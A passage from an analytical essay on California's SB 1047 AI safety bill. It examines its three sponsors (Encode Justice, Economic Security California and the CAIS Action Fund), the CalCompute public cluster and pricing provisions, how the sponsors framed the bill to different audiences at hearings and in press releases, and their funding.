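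It is harder to give the group's members credit. Membership grew from 20 or 30 in 2020 to 600 by the time of Politico's profile and nearly 900 by October 2023. TIME noted that people had compared Encode Justice to the youth movements on climate and guns, and Revanur told Politico that she expected more direct action "because we have youth on the ground". But the 900 members lived in about 30 countries, and many were too young to vote. Even if they had all lived in California, each of the state's 80 Assembly districts would have had only about 11. A network of that size cannot make many legislators fear for their seats, though it can find good witnesses and organize some phone calls.

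Revanur later came to a similar conclusion. She told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that unpaid high school and college volunteers could do things like call their members of Congress in large numbers, but that it was "really hard to translate that into genuine political outcomes". She thought the benefits had not justified the effort. She also doubted that she could honestly claim to speak for the public, because people's views on AI were varied and often half formed. Encode now prefers to bring together groups that already have a position, such as parents who blame AI companions for a child's death, and let them speak for themselves.

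Revanur had a reason to criticize the old organization, because she was defending the more professional one she now runs. But founders rarely say their own movement was politically ineffective, and the membership figures support her criticism. This suggests that a few staff and spokespeople made most of Encode Justice's contribution to SB 1047, and that the 900 volunteers mattered mainly because they gave her some standing to speak for young people.

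The volunteers became less central after the veto. In a March 2025 press release, Encode (2025) still called itself "youth-led", but the person it quoted was Calvin, who had joined from the Action Fund.

### Had it left its original cause?

A critic could say that Encode Justice had abandoned the people it set out to help. It began with concern for Black defendants whom a faulty algorithm had misjudged, and four years later it was co-sponsoring a bill that did not address discrimination. It has even dropped "Justice" from its name, which Revanur had told the Bulletin she chose with great care to express the aim of building justice into AI systems from the start. Ethics researchers made the same complaint about the pause letter in 2023, and it has more force against a group that used to work on their side.

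Encode Justice had already answered this objection in a joint letter with the Future of Life Institute. The two groups described Encode Justice's work on existing harms as unfinished, and Encode Justice declared that "we refuse to abandon" it. Its later record partly supports this. Encode helped make sharing deepfake pornography a crime and has worked on children's safety. Both efforts address present harms, but not the courtroom algorithms that Revanur started with, so the group kept its promise more in a general sense than in a specific one.

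Revanur's explanation for changing her mind is a better defense. She believes she was wrong in 2020 about how capable AI would become, and a group that learns it has misjudged a danger should change its priorities. A critic who considers a catastrophe unlikely could still object that Encode Justice diverted scarce time and attention from people facing biased software.

The two concerns are still hard to combine. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes safety and ethics research as running on largely parallel tracks. Revanur has found much the same in politics. She told 80,000 Hours that Encode was looking for candidates who would take on catastrophic risk and also had ambitious plans for nearer problems such as job losses and children's safety, and that it had found few so far.

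## Economic Security California: public computing power and limits on Big Tech

SB 1047 did nothing about biased algorithms, the issue Encode Justice began with. But when Wiener introduced the bill, two parts of it addressed Economic Security California's main complaint, that a few large companies dominated AI. CalCompute would have given researchers and startups access to publicly owned computers. The pricing provisions were meant to stop cloud companies and frontier developers from favoring some customers over others. By the time the bill reached the governor, it no longer included the pricing provisions, and CalCompute was an unfunded plan.

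### From guaranteed income to AI

The group is the California affiliate of Economic Security Project Action, which makes grants, supports research and runs issue campaigns. The wider Economic Security Project started in 2016 as a campaign for a guaranteed income, meaning regular cash payments that people can spend as they like. It helped pay for a trial in Stockton, California, that gave 125 residents $500 a month for two years. In 2019 it set up a fund for work against monopolies. That same year Chris Hughes, a co-founder of both the project and Facebook, called on the government to break up Facebook.

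The parent organization describes its aim as building "economic power for all Americans", which is broad enough to cover both causes. Economic Security California Action extended an old complaint to AI in *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), a press release issued as Wiener introduced the bill. The group's director, Teri Olle, said in the release that "a handful of corporate actors" dominated AI.

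### Three companies and their customers

The group's argument starts with the cost of computing power. Olle said that people with ideas for the next breakthrough in science or medicine could not pursue them because developing AI took more computing power and money than they had. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee supported this with figures from a Washington Post article. Meta planned to acquire 350,000 of the specialized chips that large AI models need, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68 for all its work. In 2022, companies produced 32 significant machine learning models and universities produced three. The article also quoted Fei-Fei Li, who later opposed SB 1047, as saying that the public sector lagged well behind industry in resources and talent.

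These figures show that universities could not keep up, but not who was responsible. Meta bought its chips for its own use and did not run one of the big cloud businesses. In its letter to the committee, the group called AI "inarguably among America's most concentrated markets" and said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to two of the most expensive things an AI developer needs, cloud computing and large models.

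The committee's printed extract gives no market shares, and "inarguably" is too strong. The claim is more convincing for cloud computing than for models. Committee staff gave three examples of frontier models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and only Google was on the group's list. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. These investments gave the larger companies influence over their partners, but an investor does not necessarily decide who may use a product. Developers could also get a large model free. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, people had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 300 million times. Developers still needed computers to run these models, so they could still depend on the cloud companies.

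The letter's third point was that the three companies had conflicts of interest because they owned businesses both "upstream and downstream", selling the inputs to AI as well as products made from them. For example, a cloud company with its own coding assistant might rent servers to a startup that also makes one. It could charge that startup more than it charges a firm it has invested in, or let that firm have scarce chips first. The group concluded that startups the big companies did not own were at a significant disadvantage.

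The extract shows that the companies had an opportunity to favor their own side, but it gives no example of them doing so. They also had a reason not to, since a cloud business makes money by renting to as many customers as it can, though that reason is weaker when chips are scarce. A legislator could still reasonably want a rule against favoritism before anyone had proved a case of it, much as the bill would have imposed safety duties before a disaster happened.

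It proposed two remedies. A public computing cluster would give people an alternative to private sellers, and open pricing would limit how those sellers could treat the customers who stayed with them.

Neither remedy has much to do with biological weapons or rogue AI. One practical reason the group wanted them in SB 1047 is that the bill's safety rules already applied to frontier developers and operators of very large computing clusters, and the group's complaint was about much the same firms. A drafter could add a pricing rule without defining a new set of businesses.

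The group also presented safety and competition as parts of one problem. In a statement on the Senate vote, Economic Security California Action (2024) said the bill would encourage the biggest developments in technology to serve the public as well as "a few powerful tech companies". Olle had argued in February that AI built for the public could not rely on the business practices corporations had used to gain power, and that it would be a safeguard against them. On this view, which doesn't require any opinion about extinction, a company free to release an untested model and one free to squeeze its rivals both have too much power.

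Economic Security California and the Action Fund had a shared reason to support the CalCompute cluster, whether or not it was also part of a trade between them. If only a few companies can afford to experiment on large models, outsiders will struggle to check those companies' safety claims. The early versions of the bill made research into the safe deployment of large models part of CalCompute's main purpose.

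### How CalCompute was meant to work

CalCompute was to be a "fully owned and hosted" cloud platform, with staff to run it and train and support users. The ownership wording mattered for the group's purpose because, without it, the state could have bought time on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers and given it to universities. That would have helped researchers but sent more business to the companies the group was worried about.

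The plan changed a good deal over the summer. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection obtained Wiener's promise to move the cluster from the Department of Technology to the state's university system. The amended bill of 3 July still had the old arrangement, and the final text had the new one:

| | 3 July 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who would plan it | Consultants hired by the Department of Technology | A consortium of 14 members in the Government Operations Agency |
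| Where it would be | Department of Technology | University of California, if possible |
| Main purposes | Research into safe deployment of large models; "equitable innovation" | Research and innovation that benefit the public; wider access to computing power |
| What the planners had to produce | The cluster itself, with annual progress reports | A plan for the legislature by 1 January 2026 |
| Private donations | Allowed | Allowed if the University of California ran it |
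| Public money | Nothing happens until a state budget provides it | The same |

The final version suited Economic Security California better in one respect, because wider access to computing power, which the group had asked for, was now one of the cluster's two stated purposes. Safety research was no longer a main purpose, although the plan still had to promote AI that was "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable".

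The choice of planners also moved closer to what the group wanted. Under the July text, the department had to consult, among others, national laboratories, universities, and professional associations or private-sector stakeholders. The final text listed academic institutions, labor organizations, ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest groups, along with technical experts and state officials. It no longer named companies, though a technical expert could still have come from one. The secretary of the Government Operations Agency would have chosen eight of the 14 members, and the leaders of the two houses of the legislature three each. The governor appoints the secretary, so his administration would have chosen a majority.

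But the final version, from August, only required a consortium to write a plan for a cluster, whereas the July version had required the state to create one. The consortium would have had to work out what CalCompute would cost, who should pay for it and run it, and how to choose among the people who wanted to use it. It would also have had to consider how the cluster could rely on the state's existing workforce. The location was uncertain too, because the consortium would only have had to make "reasonable efforts" to put the cluster in the University of California. The university has a good deal of independence under the state constitution, which may be why the legislature did not simply order it to host the cluster.

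Neither version specified CalCompute's size, which would have determined what it could be used for. With a modest cluster, a university team could test existing models, adapt them to medical or climate research, or train small ones. Under the bill's threshold, training a frontier model would cost more than $100 million, so a cluster that let several newcomers each train one would have needed a budget far beyond ordinary research funding. In its May statement, the group said CalCompute would serve people "who do not have hundreds of millions to invest" and would open the door to competition. The first goal was realistic, but a state cluster could probably have done much more for research than for competition with Google unless California had been willing to spend on Google's scale.

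Olle also mentioned disaster response as a use for the cluster. The July bill gave this some support by requiring the consultants to look at what computing power, data and expertise the state could call on in a security, health or natural disaster emergency. The final text omits that requirement.

### The pricing provisions

The pricing provisions would have required developers that sold access to a covered model, and companies that operated a large enough computing cluster, to publish a uniform price list. Both would also have had to avoid "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" when they set prices or decided whom to serve. Wiener told the Senate committee that the aim was to give smaller startups the same opportunities as larger players.

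The price list had the most force because it would let a startup see whether it was paying more than a rival for the same service. The other terms were weaker, since unlawful discrimination was already illegal and the bill did not define "noncompetitive activity". The July bill backed the price list with the same maximum penalties as the safety rules, set as a share of what a model cost to train. That formula made less sense for cloud companies, because a company that overcharged a startup for servers might not have trained a covered model at all.

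The rules would have done less for small customers than the group suggested in its letter, because they applied only to very large clusters, those that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size could train a model at the bill's main threshold of 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. A startup that rented a few hundred chips in a smaller data center would not have benefited.

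The letter also told senators that the bill "disallows price discrimination", but the bill only required the price list to be uniform "at a given level of quality and quantity". A cloud company could therefore have offered lower rates for very large purchases, which mostly big companies can make. Equal prices would not have made computing power affordable either, because most startups couldn't pay for a $100 million training run even if everyone were charged the same.

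Wiener removed the price lists in the August amendments. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on the campaign's website, startups and larger companies had both warned that the clause as drafted could have unintended consequences. Large cloud companies had an obvious reason to object, but the startups' objection is more damaging to the group's case because the rule was supposed to help startups.

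They may have been worried about losing discounts. Cloud companies often give young firms free credits or special terms, hoping to keep them as customers, and a uniform price list could have made that difficult. The bill let cluster operators offer free or cheaper access to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers, but it had no such exception for startups. It had no exceptions for developers selling access to models, so a lab might have had trouble giving a university a discount. A better draft could have dealt with the discount problem, for example by banning worse terms for a seller's competitors while allowing special offers to small firms. Public prices can also help a few large sellers match one another instead of competing, and that is harder to prevent with any public list.

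It is unclear whether any one company got the clause removed. *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi's detailed explanation of the nearly final bill, reported that Anthropic was behind many of the changes made that month. Anthropic sold access to its models and would have had to publish a price list if it trained a covered model, but that alone does not show that it asked for this change.

The final bill dropped section 22605, which had contained the pricing provisions. It kept section 22604, which regulated cloud companies for safety reasons. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the cluster would have had to find out who the customer was, how they were paying and whether they intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. These rules served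 the Action Fund's aims but did nothing about market power. The only parts left for Economic Security California were CalCompute and a sentence in the bill's findings stating that the state should make computing power accessible to academics and startups as well as large companies.

### No money, and the wrong donors

CalCompute's most obvious weakness was that nobody had agreed to pay for it. The whole section would have taken effect only if a future state budget included money for it. Without that money, the 14 members would not have met even to plan the cluster.

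The timetable made this worse. California normally passes its budget in June, so if the governor had signed the bill in September 2024, the consortium might not have had money until mid-2025. Its plan was due on 1 January 2026, which would have left about six months to appoint members, survey the state's computing facilities, estimate costs and design a public institution.

A supporter could fairly defend the August text by saying that it makes sense to estimate a project's cost before funding it, and that a bill can leave a useful framework for later legislators. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* set up a similar consortium in 2025. This defense is weaker for Economic Security California's publicity. In May the group said that SB 1047 "will create CalCompute", but by July at the latest the bill made this conditional on the budget.

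If the state did not fund CalCompute, private donors might. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told the Senate committee that donations would probably come from the same Big Tech companies that the bill was meant to regulate. It warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over a public body that the body serves the industry. A company that paid for much of the cluster might expect a say in which projects could use it, and the state might hesitate to regulate a company whose money it needed. The institute wanted the state to limit who could donate and how much say donors had, and to use public money where it could.

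Committee staff had a similar concern and suggested that Wiener add transparency and accountability measures to stop the wider industry from co-opting the project. The July bill still allowed donations without special limits. The final text allowed them only if the University of California hosted the cluster, and it required the plan to describe in detail any proposed partnership, contract or licensing agreement with a technology company. But it did not cap what a company could give or prevent donors from influencing the choice of projects. A complete ban on corporate money would have protected CalCompute's independence, but with no public money set aside, it might also have prevented the cluster from being built.

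The industry did not seem threatened by CalCompute. Chamber of Progress opposed the bill but praised its inclusion. This helped the sponsors by giving them one part of the bill that both sides liked. It also suggests that the cluster would have done little to disturb the large cloud companies. A public facility for academics and small firms would have taken few of their paying customers, whereas the pricing provisions would have changed how they did business with all the users of their largest clusters. CalCompute survived until the final vote and the pricing provisions did not. That is roughly what one would expect if industry pressure mattered, though the drafting problems were real too.

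### Would the safety rules have protected the giants?

Economic Security California opposed concentrated power, so the most uncomfortable criticism it faced was that SB 1047 would concentrate power further. Chamber of Progress argued that the bill gave special treatment to the largest existing models and to "derivative models" built on them. A company that adapted another company's model would have had lighter duties than one that trained an equally powerful model from scratch. Startups would therefore have had a reason to build on the largest companies' models instead of competing with them.

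This objection has some merit, but the special treatment also protected small companies. Most startups adapt existing models because they can't afford to train large ones. If the bill had treated adapters and original developers alike, far more small firms would have had to write safety protocols and test for critical harms. The coalition of business associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had the opposite complaint, that the bill went too far because it covered fine-tuning by customers further down the line.

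Wiener replied in April that the rules applied only to a handful of developers whose models cost more than $100 million, and that the vast majority of startups would have no new duties. The bill did not quite guarantee this at the time. The version then before the Senate committee had no dollar threshold, and it covered any model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations or could be expected to perform about as well as one that was. The second test could have covered a newcomer that found a much cheaper way to match the leading labs, which is the sort of company a competition campaigner should want to protect. By June the bill had added the dollar threshold and dropped the performance test, which made Wiener's reply much stronger.

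It still left out the company that wanted to become the next Anthropic. Paying for audits, testing and lawyers would have been a larger burden for such a company than for Google. But a firm that can spend $100 million on computing power for one model is not small, and if Nathan Calvin's estimate was right, compliance would have added less than a tenth to the cost of training. The price of computing power was a much bigger obstacle to new competitors.

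The objection that liability would discourage the release of open models was harder for Economic Security California to answer, because free models give startups an alternative to buying access from the large labs. Meta was among the companies that raised it, according to The Markup. The $100 million threshold does not resolve this objection, because a startup with no duties under the bill would still lose out if Meta stopped giving Llama away. Meta had its own interests to protect, but more than 130 startup founders also signed a letter Y Combinator circulated against the bill. CalCompute could have offset some of the loss by letting people train and share their own models, but only if the state had paid for a large cluster.

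Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters about the bill, and Google claimed it would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. Companies don't usually fight a law they expect to protect them from competition, so this is some evidence against the idea that SB 1047 favored the largest companies. It isn't conclusive, because a large company may oppose a rule that costs it money even if the rule would hurt its smaller rivals more.

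## How the sponsors presented one bill to different audiences

The three sponsors described SB 1047 quite differently when Wiener introduced it in February 2024. By the summer they shared several arguments, and at one hearing their speakers made some of each other's arguments. This shift was partly due to their choice of audience, but more to the growing opposition from technology companies.

Two press releases from the launch of SB 1047 emphasized different parts of the bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced safety standards for the largest models and warned of biological weapons, cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure. Economic Security California Action presented the bill mainly as a computing measure, putting the "public cloud" in its headline and opening with CalCompute. Its release mentioned safety testing but named no catastrophe that the testing might prevent.

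Wiener's release also included a statement from each sponsor. Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice wanted to protect "our generation and future generations of Californians". Teri Olle of Economic Security California talked about corporate dominance and CalCompute and did not mention safety. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund mentioned AI's most severe risks, but he also wanted AI innovations to be accessible to academics and startups, which was Olle's subject, so the sponsors' messages overlapped from the start.

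### The hearing of 18 June

The Assembly's privacy committee allowed each side two main witnesses, who had two minutes each. Other supporters could only give their name, organization and position. With three sponsors, one had to go without a main witness. That was the Action Fund, which knew the most about catastrophic risk, and its lobbyist only registered support.

Wiener spoke first. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he gave the bill two purposes, first "to support competition and innovation in AI" and second to reduce risk. That is an odd order for a bill made up mostly of safety duties, and in April he had put risk first. But opponents were now focusing on innovation. Meta, for example, told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup.

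He also spent much of the hearing explaining what he had kept out of the bill. Some people in the AI field had urged him to require a government license for powerful models. Others wanted strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm even if it had acted reasonably, or a right for private citizens to sue. He had refused all three and called the bill "light touch". Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, replied that nobody else had described it to him quite that way.

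Wiener made the bill sound milder than it was. He told the committee that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophic harm had happened. But his office had written in February that the attorney general could also act when a developer's negligence posed an imminent threat to public safety. The August amendments later narrowed the power to seek penalties before any harm.

Revanur testified next, as the 19-year-old leader of a global youth movement. She said young people had been "robbed of a say" in how AI was developed, while companies raced to release more powerful models and left consumers and the public to bear the risks. She blamed the companies' concern for profits and accused Big Tech of "destructive fearmongering" about the bill. She wanted safety standards, a clearer duty of care based on existing negligence law, and a public computing cluster to "democratize transformative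 innovation", but she did not name any weapon, attack or accident that the bill might prevent.

Ari Kagan represented Economic Security California, but he told the committee he was also there as the founder of an AI startup that helped nonprofits build better donation software. He said the bill dealt with "an extremely narrow category of risks", such as an AI that could wipe out California's electric grid or one that could cause another global pandemic. He said current models could not do these things, but the next generation might. Opponents wanted to wait for an AI version of Chernobyl or Three Mile Island, which he thought would be too late.

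Kagan argued that voluntary promises would "punish responsible actors", because a careful company would fall behind its competitors, so a law should hold every company to the same standard. This is close to Calvin's argument about competition. Kagan did not mention CalCompute, cloud prices or monopoly. A legislator who knew the sponsors only by reputation would have expected Kagan, rather than Revanur, to discuss public computing, and the Action Fund, rather than Kagan, to discuss pandemics.

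Practical reasons could explain this. Opponents often said the bill would hurt startups. Their first witness that day, who ran a small weather-forecasting company in San Diego, worried that rules for the biggest models would harm firms like his that build on them. A startup founder could answer that concern with more authority than a professional campaigner. The Action Fund did not speak, so someone else had to tell the committee what kind of disaster the bill was about, and Wiener had already described CalCompute and the pricing provisions in his opening. Or Kagan may simply have talked about what worried him most.

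Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, took the technical questions. Wiener brought him to all three policy hearings where the sponsors testified. METR took no position on legislation, though it had ties to the AI safety community. Painter told Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin that safety testing took weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and a few million. Calvin later gave a similar estimate, in August, but Painter's was more useful to Wiener because it didn't come from a sponsor.

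The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, made the point Kagan had left out, saying that CalCompute might be "one of the most amazing things this bill will do" because it would create competition and so make everyone safer.

### April and July

Revanur had also praised public computing at the first hearing, on 2 April. According to CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), she told the senators that CalCompute would give "young innovators" a chance to compete. The rest of her testimony was more personal than in June. She said she had watched friends her age become addicted to screens, and that social media had nudged some of her peers toward suicide. She also described two new OpenAI products, one that made realistic video from a short text prompt and another that could copy a person's voice from a short clip.

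These examples were vivid coming from a 19-year-old, but SB 1047 didn't deal with social media or ordinary deepfakes. Revanur left all of them out of her June testimony, which was less memorable but described the bill more accurately.

Calvin, the other witness in April, made the case one would expect from the Action Fund. He described how fast AI was improving, listed recent warnings from officials and scientists, and mentioned the Biden administration's concern about cyberattacks and about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. His time began to run out as he reached the endorsements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Olle only registered her group's support.

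Economic Security California's parts of the bill still helped Wiener respond to a concern about inequality. Senator María Elena Durazo had liked what Revanur said about equity and asked Wiener to be much more deliberate about it, pointing out that millions of Californians still had no internet connection. Wiener first mentioned Bauer-Kahan's separate bill on algorithmic discrimination. He then cited CalCompute, the pricing provisions and whistleblower protection as the parts of SB 1047 that leveled the field. None of these would have connected anyone to the internet, but without CalCompute and the pricing provisions he would have had very little to offer Durazo.

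He also used the question to attack Chamber of Progress, which had just told the committee that the bill would protect the tech giants. He said the group's members included Google, Meta and Amazon. So both sides were already claiming to oppose Big Tech.

At the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July, the sponsors' witnesses were Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), shows that Hendrycks spent much of his two minutes on his qualifications. He had developed a mathematical function that ChatGPT uses and had worked with the company Scale AI to make a test related to weapons of mass destruction. He said research alone would not be enough to make AI safe, but he didn't describe any scenario in which AI would go wrong.

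He was more pointed when legislators asked questions. He said that society had failed to get ahead of the risks from social media. He also said it was unwise to rely on AI companies' promises, because Meta and Microsoft had disbanded teams working on responsible AI and safety staff had left OpenAI. Encode Justice had been making the same two arguments about social media and self-regulation.

Gandhi's testimony was angrier. He said the campaign had brought threats against people in his organization and attacks on its credibility, though he did not say from whom. He said almost every major AI lab had promised similar safeguards at the Seoul summit in May, and that the bill was "simply codifying" what the industry already called best practice. He then asked the legislators to imagine that someone had asked Facebook a decade earlier whether it had tried to find out how its algorithms affected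 society.

None of the sponsors' witnesses mentioned human extinction in their testimony at these three hearings, although it was the subject of the Center for AI Safety's best-known statement. In April, senators brought up killer machines themselves. Dave Min joked that he knew about AI from *Terminator 2*, and Roger Niello, more seriously, recommended *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer kills astronauts. The sponsors probably judged that they could win a vote on safety testing without persuading anyone that AI could cause extinction.

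### The general public and progressives

Gandhi wrote for a wider readership in *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*, an opinion article in CalMatters. He listed much the same harms as Kagan had, saying AI systems might create bioweapons or crash critical infrastructure, and he again compared AI to social media. But he was far ruder about the other side. He accused Google and Meta of "crying wolf" about startups leaving California. He called "effective accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible, "tech zealots" and said they dreamed of machines replacing humans.

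He had said nothing like that to the Judiciary Committee, where he described the bill's safeguards as extremely reasonable. He clearly adjusted his tone to his audience, but his argument hardly changed. In both places he said that the companies had already promised to do these things, that the bill would affect only the largest developers, and that his generation would have to live with the results. In the article he also insisted that he was not a Luddite, answering a suspicion that older campaigners don't face.

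Economic Security California changed its arguments as well as its tone. Kagan's testimony to legislators had described catastrophes without mentioning monopolies. Ten days later, on 28 June, Olle answered corporate critics in a statement that Economic Security Project Action (2024) published. She accused Big Tech and its "wealthy investors" of using monopoly power and massive budgets to sway lawmakers. After the internet and social media, she said, nobody could count on the industry to regulate itself. She left out the catastrophes, making no mention of a pandemic or the electric grid.

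Olle's vocabulary suggests that she was speaking to progressives, though perhaps not only to them. In Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), she called CalCompute a "public option" for AI development, a phrase that American progressives know from the long campaign for government health insurance. The group used it again for a later version of the cluster in its *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025). Anyone could read these press releases, and the complaint about Big Tech also appealed to some conservatives. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* quoted Devon Mathis, a Republican in the Assembly, who said it was time for Big Tech to play by "some kind of a rule, not a lot, but something".

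### The industry and the governor

Much of the reassurance to the technology industry came from Wiener. His February release included statements from two startup founders. Evan Conrad of the San Francisco Compute Company welcomed the bill's support for academic research and startups, and Eric Ries of Answer.AI wanted basic precautions from the biggest labs and no burden on smaller companies. At the July hearing, Wiener denied that the bill would send developers to prison for mistakes. He said its perjury clause applied only to people who deliberately lied to the government, as on a tax return.

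Senator Scott Wiener was less patient with large companies. When OpenAI came out against the bill in August, he replied that its letter did not criticize a single provision (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). He also rejected the warning that businesses would leave the state as a "tired" argument (LAist, *California's big AI regulation bill*).

A week later the Assembly passed the bill, and Senator Scott Wiener's office published the sponsors' reactions together in a release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Calvin praised "months of constructive engagement across industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders". Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure that put the companies' own commitments into law. But Olle said it was time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power" and that the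 bill would "flip the script".

A company that read all three statements might have wondered whether SB 1047 was a small adjustment or an attack on its power. The statements can be reconciled, because a legal duty to do what a company already does adds little burden in a normal year but takes away the company's freedom to stop. That is a real change in who decides, though a smaller one than Olle described. The bill gave the attorney general some power over AI companies but gave the public as a whole almost none.

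The appeals to Governor Newsom combined flattery with a warning. In her August statement, Olle told him that he could make California a global leader in both safety and innovation, but that if he refused to sign, a handful of chief executives and investors would decide what was safe for millions of people. Gandhi wrote in his article that the choice was between a future where many people shared AI's benefits and one where its harms fell mostly on vulnerable groups and the young. Wiener was more careful when Patterson asked him in July what the governor would do. He said he could not speak for Newsom, but that they both wanted to avoid stifling innovation.

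After the veto, each sponsor returned to its original theme. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, quoted Calvin on an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Olle blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". Gandhi did not want young people to inherit a world "bearing the costs of what gets broken along the way", but he also warned about the power grid, biological weapons and the financial system. The same three statements appeared in the sponsors' joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

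### Separate audiences or a shared script?

The main messages compare as follows:

| Audience | Speaker and occasion | Harm stressed | Who was to blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Revanur, 18 June hearing | Large-scale risks imposed on a generation with no say | AI companies racing for profit; Big Tech | Safety standards and public computing |
| Legislators | Kagan, 18 June hearing | Loss of the electric grid; a pandemic | Competition among a few companies | The same rules for every large developer |
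| General public | Gandhi, opinion article | Bioweapons; a repeat of social media's mistakes | Google, Meta and "tech zealots" | Making the companies' promises binding |
| Progressives (probably) | Olle, 28 June statement | Technology that answers to nobody | Big Tech and its investors | Safety rules that put the public good first |
| Technology industry | Wiener, hearings and August statements | Extreme safety risks | Critics who exaggerated the bill | A "light touch" law that spared startups |
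| Governor | Olle, 28 August statement | A few executives deciding what is safe | Big Tech's chief executives and investors | Signing the bill |

The sponsors' choice of themes depended only partly on their audience. At the hearings, where they addressed the same listeners, they sounded somewhat alike. But they sounded most distinct in their joint press releases, which also had a single readership, so the theme there depended more on the speaker than on the reader. Each group had a reason to say something of its own, since three interchangeable quotations would be useless to a reporter.

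Kagan's testimony is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Astral Codex Ten's description of the bill as two wish lists combined. In Economic Security California's only turn as a main witness at these hearings, Kagan talked about the other list, although that description suggests the group would have promoted its own.

There is better evidence that the sponsors converged on shared arguments, though they did not all use each one equally. All three groups said that the companies had already promised to do what the bill required. Revanur and Kagan said so in June, and Hendrycks and Gandhi in July. Even Olle complained that the public depended on "voluntary commitments" in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Encode Justice and Economic Security California made most of the attacks on "Big Tech." Calvin, Hendrycks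 and Kagan did not use the phrase at the hearings or in these press statements.

In their April testimony, neither Revanur nor Calvin mentioned voluntary promises or accused Big Tech of fighting the bill. The committee's chair, Thomas Umberg, said that day that he had received only two letters in opposition, along with "a bazillion phone calls". The Seoul summit and a much louder campaign against SB 1047 followed. By June, the sponsors could cite new voluntary promises, and opponents were saying the requirements were impossible to meet. These changes would also explain why the same groups made different arguments to legislators in April and June.

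The companies' Seoul commitments to test their models were a strong reply to anyone who said that safety testing could not be done. But they did not address objections to liability, because the companies had not agreed to be sued over their models. Wiener himself told the June committee that he thought the fundamental objection was about liability.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified against the bill in July, went further and said that no law was needed because, if researchers published credible safety tests, pressure from the public and competitors would make companies do well on them. That pressure may get companies to run a test and publish a good score, but it is much less likely to make a company hold back an expensive model that has done badly.

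The comparison with social media spread most widely. Revanur used it in April, Wiener in June when Irwin asked what harm there was in waiting, Olle ten days later, and Hendrycks and Gandhi in July. It was easy to share because it required no view about biological weapons or monopolies. But social media did its damage gradually and to individuals, while SB 1047 concerned sudden disasters, so the comparison supports regulating a technology early better than it supports this particular bill. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that more than 20 groups made the same comparison in a 2025 letter to Newsom about SB 53, and that Revanur's organization was one of the main forces behind that coalition.

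## Were the sponsors three constituencies or one network?

Some critics thought the three sponsors of SB 1047 were not separate groups. The bill looked like the common cause of safety researchers, young activists and progressive economists, an impression that means something only if the sponsors were independent of one another. Garry Tan wrote "EA just doing EA things" in reply, according to Goldman, to a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism, some of which had received money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tan did not elaborate, but the implication was that one small, well-funded movement was posing as a broad coalition.

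Supporters could point to the groups' separate histories. In June 2021, The Star's *'Adults have failed'* described Encode Justice as a digital rights group that had grown out of the fight over bail algorithms. The group was starting to oppose software that monitors students during exams or tries to predict which of them will be violent. Economic Security Project had begun with guaranteed income. Scott Alexander, who follows AI safety closely, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the Center for AI Safety was the one sponsor he "already knew about", and joked that Economic Security Project Action "isn't part of our conspiracy".

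### The Center for AI Safety and its donors

Tallinn makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes the amounts it recommends. The totals for the sponsors and their parent organizations are:

| Recipient | Second half of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $909,000 | $2,446,000 | $289,000 |
| Action Fund | $600,000 | $2,621,000 | $772,000 |
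| Encode Justice (later Encode) | None | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| Economic Security Project | None | None | None |

The Action Fund's $600,000 was an advance that replaced a smaller recommendation, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained in its notes for that round. Some of the Center's money could not have helped with SB 1047, because Tallinn gave $300,000 of it in 2024 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a federal agency.

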